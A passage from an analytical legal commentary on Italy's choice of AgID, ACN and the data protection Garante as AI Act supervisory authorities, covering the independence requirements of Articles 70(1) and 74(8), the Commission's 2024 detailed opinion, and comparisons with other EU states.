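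Another condition concerned liability. The Garante will sometimes act as a notified body and check a system before the police adopt it. The AI Act requires a notified body to have liability insurance unless the state assumes liability or is itself directly responsible for the check, and the Garante asked the government to say which arrangement applied. If the Garante approved a face recognition system that later led to a wrongful arrest, the victim would need to know whether to seek compensation from the Garante or the state. The Garante would also have to supervise a system it had approved. This awkward position follows from the AI Act and would exist in any member state.

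The last condition was that the Garante take part in sandbox projects that use personal data, as Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires. This also protects companies. Without its involvement, a start-up might spend months testing a medical chatbot with AgID and ACN, then learn from the Garante that it had no right to use the patients' records.

The government had to ask for this opinion but did not have to follow it. It is unconfirmed whether the final decree, which is three articles longer than the draft, meets any of the four conditions.

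The Garante also objected to the rule against new spending. It said its funding was insufficient for its existing work, including its new areas under the AI Act, and asked for a full review of its budget without giving a figure. In March 2024 Stanzione had said that the Garante already had the competence to supervise the whole Act. If Parliament had given it that role under the same spending rule, its funding shortage would probably have been worse.

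## Whether EU law requires an independent body

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and there is a dispute over what this requires of AgID and ACN. On a narrow reading, an authority must decide each case on the evidence, which a government agency can do as long as ministers stay out of individual cases. On a broad reading, the authority must also be outside government direction, however well it behaves.

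Under the broad reading, Italy breached the Act when it named AgID and ACN. A breach under the narrow reading would require evidence that the government had interfered in the agencies' work, and the decree that gives them their powers took effect only in October.

### Two readings of Article 70(1)

The wording favours the narrow reading. It concerns how authorities exercise their powers and does not mention who appoints their heads, how long those heads serve or who funds the authorities. The same paragraph lets each state arrange the tasks according to its organisational needs.

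The phrase also predates the AI Act. Article 11(2) of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation uses the same terms for the bodies that inspect toys and machinery, which in Italy include ministries. Villani's *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act* (2024) describes the AI Act's market surveillance authorities as operating under that regulation. If the phrase required independence from government, Italy's ministries could not inspect those products.

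Cappai's legal analysis *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, written after the Senate's vote of March 2025, concludes that the Act is neutral about which bodies a state names. Choosing the Garante would satisfy the Act, but another arrangement might too. Cappai thinks AgID and ACN may be independent enough for the Act, although they are certainly not independent authorities in the Italian sense.

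The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended in July 2024 that member states appoint these authorities as regulators under the AI Act. According to Cappai, its reasons were the authorities' existing expertise and the benefit of a single contact point for companies and the public. These reasons support choosing data protection authorities but do not show that EU law requires it.

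Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes defended the broad reading in January 2025. They argued that an "independent" body must be outside the government's political direction, with members appointed without the executive's influence. On that view, Article 70(1) excludes AgID and ACN. Their argument relies heavily on the Italian distinction between government agencies and independent authorities, which cannot settle the meaning of an EU regulation that applies in 27 legal systems.

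Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice give the broad reading better support. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court held that regional governments could not oversee data protection authorities, because the mere risk of political influence compromised their independence. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), it found that freedom from instructions did not make Austria's authority sufficiently independent, because its office was part of the Federal Chancellery and the chancellor had a right to information about its work. AgID and ACN would probably fail both tests.

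However, both cases concerned a directive that required "complete independence", and the EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection. Article 70(1) leaves out the word "complete", and the treaties have no equivalent rule for AI. The judgments show what strict independence involves, but not that every AI authority needs it.

Another argument for independence is that the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as the market. Cappai argues that a regulator applying such rules can often choose between two plausible interpretations, one stricter and one more permissive, and that its priorities affect the choice. Cappai illustrates this with the Garante's cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2024, the Garante warned OpenAI and the Italian publisher GEDI that their agreement on using newspaper content could breach data protection law. ACN will face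 similar choices, and a government that wants a national AI champion may prefer the more permissive interpretation. This is a good reason to want an independent regulator, but it cannot create a requirement that is not in Article 70(1).

### The stricter rule in Article 74(8)

The Act is much more specific about high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. For these, Article 74(8) requires each state to name either a data protection authority or another body designated under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing and criminal justice.

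Those conditions require the authority to act with complete independence and take instructions from nobody. It must have its own staff, adequate resources and a separate public budget. Its members must serve for at least four years, and the state may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job.

The directive allows a government to appoint an independent body's members if the procedure is transparent. The coalition acknowledged this but argued that agencies that exist to carry out government policy still did not qualify. It was right about the areas in Article 74(8), because a minister may choose the head of an independent body but may not then tell the body what to do.

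The contrast between the two articles is the main legal argument for the government's choice. If Article 70(1) already required this degree of independence from every authority, Article 74(8) would hardly need to impose it for a few areas. The coalition maintained that both provisions refer to the same kind of body, but on that reading Article 74(8) adds little. Article 70(1) could also be read as requiring some structural protection against interference, but not the directive's full set. It does not specify what that protection would be.

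Choosing the Garante was the easiest way for Italy to comply with Article 74(8), but Italy could also have set up another body that met the conditions.

Article 74(8) leaves out other systems that can greatly affect people's lives. Suppose the state pensions and welfare institute used AI to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, but the article doesn't cover them, so ACN would supervise them. An agency under the prime minister would then check how a public body carries out the government's welfare policy. The case for an independent inspector is at least as strong here as for a company's hiring tool. However, the EU's legislators, not Italy's, left benefits off the article's list.

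### What the Commission wrote in November 2024

The Commission commented on the Italian bill through a procedure for preventing new trade barriers. Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, a state must send the Commission its draft technical rules on products and digital services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. The Commission can reply with comments, which the state must take into account as far as possible, or with a detailed opinion, a formal objection that the draft may obstruct the single market. For rules on digital services, a detailed opinion extends the wait to four months, and the state must report what it intends to do.

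The Commission answered Italy's notification (2024/0438/IT) with detailed opinion C(2024) 7814. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, dates the opinion to 4 November 2024, while the law firm Hogan Lovells dates it to 5 November. There is a more serious disagreement about its contents.

Burelli, drawing on an annex to the Chamber of Deputies' record of 11 November, reports that the opinion concerned two provisions of the bill. Article 5(1)(d) directed public buyers to favour AI suppliers that kept critical data in data centres in Italy, which could disadvantage centres elsewhere in the EU. Article 23 required broadcasters and platforms to label AI-generated content in ways that overlapped with the AI Act's rules. Burelli does not mention the choice of authorities.

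The coalition, citing records of the Senate's committee on EU policies, wrote that the Commission had also reminded Italy that its AI authorities must have the independence set out in the Law Enforcement Directive. It listed the conditions, including the investigative powers in Article 47 of the directive, which Article 74(8) of the AI Act does not mention.

Cappai offers some indirect support by citing the opinion in a footnote to his remark that the agencies are not independent authorities, but he does not describe its contents.

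The two accounts are compatible if the Commission formally objected to Articles 5 and 23 and added a comment about independence. Burelli explains that the bill's definition of AI models drew no formal objection because it was not a technical rule. A provision that names a supervisory authority does not look like one either, so the Commission may only have commented on it. The coalition described the reminder as one of several *osservazioni*, the word that the Italian version of the directive uses for comments, but this is weak evidence because it is also an everyday word for remarks.

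It is also uncertain how much of AI supervision the reminder covered. The coalition took it to apply to all the national authorities. The Commission probably meant only policing, borders, justice and elections, though without its exact words this is an inference. The AI Act refers to the directive's conditions in Article 74(8), which concerns those areas. The Commission also had reason to raise them, because the bill preserved the Garante's existing powers but did not name it as a market surveillance authority. The bill therefore had a problem even on the narrow reading of Article 70(1).

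*Italy has its law on artificial intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, says the Commission "rejected" the first draft. That is too strong, because a detailed opinion delays a rule but does not veto it. Italy had to wait until about December 2024 by Burelli's estimate, and the Senate did not vote until March 2025.

Parliament kept the choice of AgID and ACN but softened the clause on data centres. The bill said that public buyers should favour suppliers using Italian data centres. The enacted text, as reproduced by Cesvot, a support centre for voluntary organisations in Tuscany, says only that they may do so.

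Burelli warned that unresolved conflicts between the bill and EU law could lead to an infringement procedure, in which the Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice. No such case over Italy's choice of authorities is publicly known.

Decree 179/2026 gives the Garante the areas in Article 74(8), which probably resolves the Commission's concern if it was limited to those areas. If the concern covered all AI supervision, most of it remains, because ACN is still the general supervisor.

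### How the three bodies compare

Decree-Laws 83/2012 and 82/2021 place AgID and ACN, respectively, under the prime minister's authority. The table compares the two agencies with the Garante.

| | AgID | ACN | Garante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | The prime minister or a delegated minister, after a public call for candidates | The prime minister, after the Council of Ministers has discussed the choice | Parliament, which elects all four board members |
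| Protection from dismissal in EU law | None specific to the post | None specific to the post; the prime minister can dismiss the head | Dismissal only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for the job |
| Who gives it direction | The prime minister or a delegated minister | The prime minister, who directs cybersecurity policy | Nobody |
| Main source of money | State funding | State funding | A fund in the state budget |
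| Who limits staff numbers | The government, by decree within the law | The government, by decree within the law | Parliament, by law |

AgID, ACN and the Garante all depend on the state budget, so they differ less in funding than in how their leaders are appointed and dismissed and who can direct their work.

However, a power to direct an agency's policy does not necessarily include a power to decide its cases. Article 1(2) of Law 132/2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) requires courts and officials to interpret the law in conformity with the AI Act. An Italian court could therefore hold that the prime minister may set ACN's general priorities but may not tell it whom to inspect or fine. Such a ruling would give the agency some protection under the narrow reading, although neither the law nor the draft decree expressly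 states this limit.

### Where the decree lets the government in

Three provisions in the Italian government's June draft of the decree affect how independently the agencies can work.

Under Article 12, AgID and ACN must tell the Coordination Committee when they start negotiating a cooperation agreement and when they sign one. The committee may also give guidance on these agreements, so it could influence the terms on which ACN works with the Garante. The draft refers to guidance, not orders, and gives the committee no power over individual inspections.

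Under Article 15(3), ACN's inspection rules can take effect only if ACN proposes them and the prime minister issues a decree. Rules on notice periods and access to premises would be unremarkable, but a rule requiring ACN to consult the government before acting against certain companies would be hard to reconcile with Article 70(1) on either reading.

Under Article 25, the money from fines goes back to the agencies through the economy ministry, and AgID gets its share only after the economy minister issues a decree. Each agency therefore has a financial interest in fining companies, while a ministry controls the payments. The sums may prove small, but a regulator that must act "without bias" would be better off without either pressure.

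Cappai accepted that the agencies might be independent enough and was more critical of the committee. In his view, the AI Act calls for both political direction and independent supervision, and a state should keep them apart. The national AI strategy belongs to the government, so he saw no need to involve the Garante in it. He thought enforcement should be coordinated on neutral ground, without ministries and away from Palazzo Chigi, the prime minister's office. He suspected that the drafters had wrongly copied the European AI Board, where each member state has a representative, when Italy had no domestic need for such a body.

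He pointed to Italy's existing model for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The communications regulator, AGCOM, coordinates enforcement, and the Garante and the competition authority cooperate with it through agreements. A similar arrangement for AI would keep AgID and ACN but remove the prime minister's office from contacts between regulators. It would not satisfy the broad reading of Article 70(1), but it would reduce the risk of interference with few drawbacks.

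Cappai also found a gap in how the Garante would get technical help. Under Article 77(3) of the AI Act, an authority that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system when the documents are not enough. If the Garante suspected that a hiring tool misused applicants' data, it might need ACN to arrange the test. Cappai wanted the law to specify what happens if ACN refuses or does not reply, but the draft decree does not deal with a refusal. A government agency could therefore hold up an independent authority's investigation.

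### Promoting, using and supervising AI

Both agencies must also promote AI, though ACN only in relation to cybersecurity. The government buys and uses AI systems that ACN may have to inspect.

The sandbox combines these roles. Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, authorities cannot fine a company for breaching the Act during the tests if it follows its testing plan and their guidance in good faith. The Coordination Committee sets the order of entry, so it helps decide which companies get this protection first. After helping a company develop a product, ACN may have to investigate that company once the product is on sale.

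A regulator can promote AI without being biased, and the AI Act expects authorities to support innovation through sandboxes. But in Italy the government directs the agencies, funds AI companies and uses AI itself, so its interests could affect several stages of the same case.

### What other countries chose

Denmark, Spain and Germany also use government agencies, according to Cappai. Denmark gave the main role to its Agency for Digital Government and separate roles to the data protection authority and the courts' administration. Spain attached its new AI agency to its digital ministry. A Spanish draft law of March 2025 would have the data protection agency supervise biometric and border systems, the judiciary's governing council supervise systems that affect justice, and the electoral board supervise systems that affect elections.

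In its 2025 draft law, the German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, as the main authority. It planned an independent chamber inside the agency for the areas in Article 74(8). The government thus treated strict independence as a requirement for particular areas, much as Italy did, but tried to meet that requirement without bringing in another regulator.

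In the Netherlands, by contrast, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure jointly advised in November 2024 that the data protection authority should supervise most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

These choices by other member states make it harder to argue that Article 70(1) plainly forbids designating government agencies. They do not prove that Italy's choice is lawful, since several governments can misread the same article, but a Commission case against Italy on that ground would also call the other states' arrangements into question.
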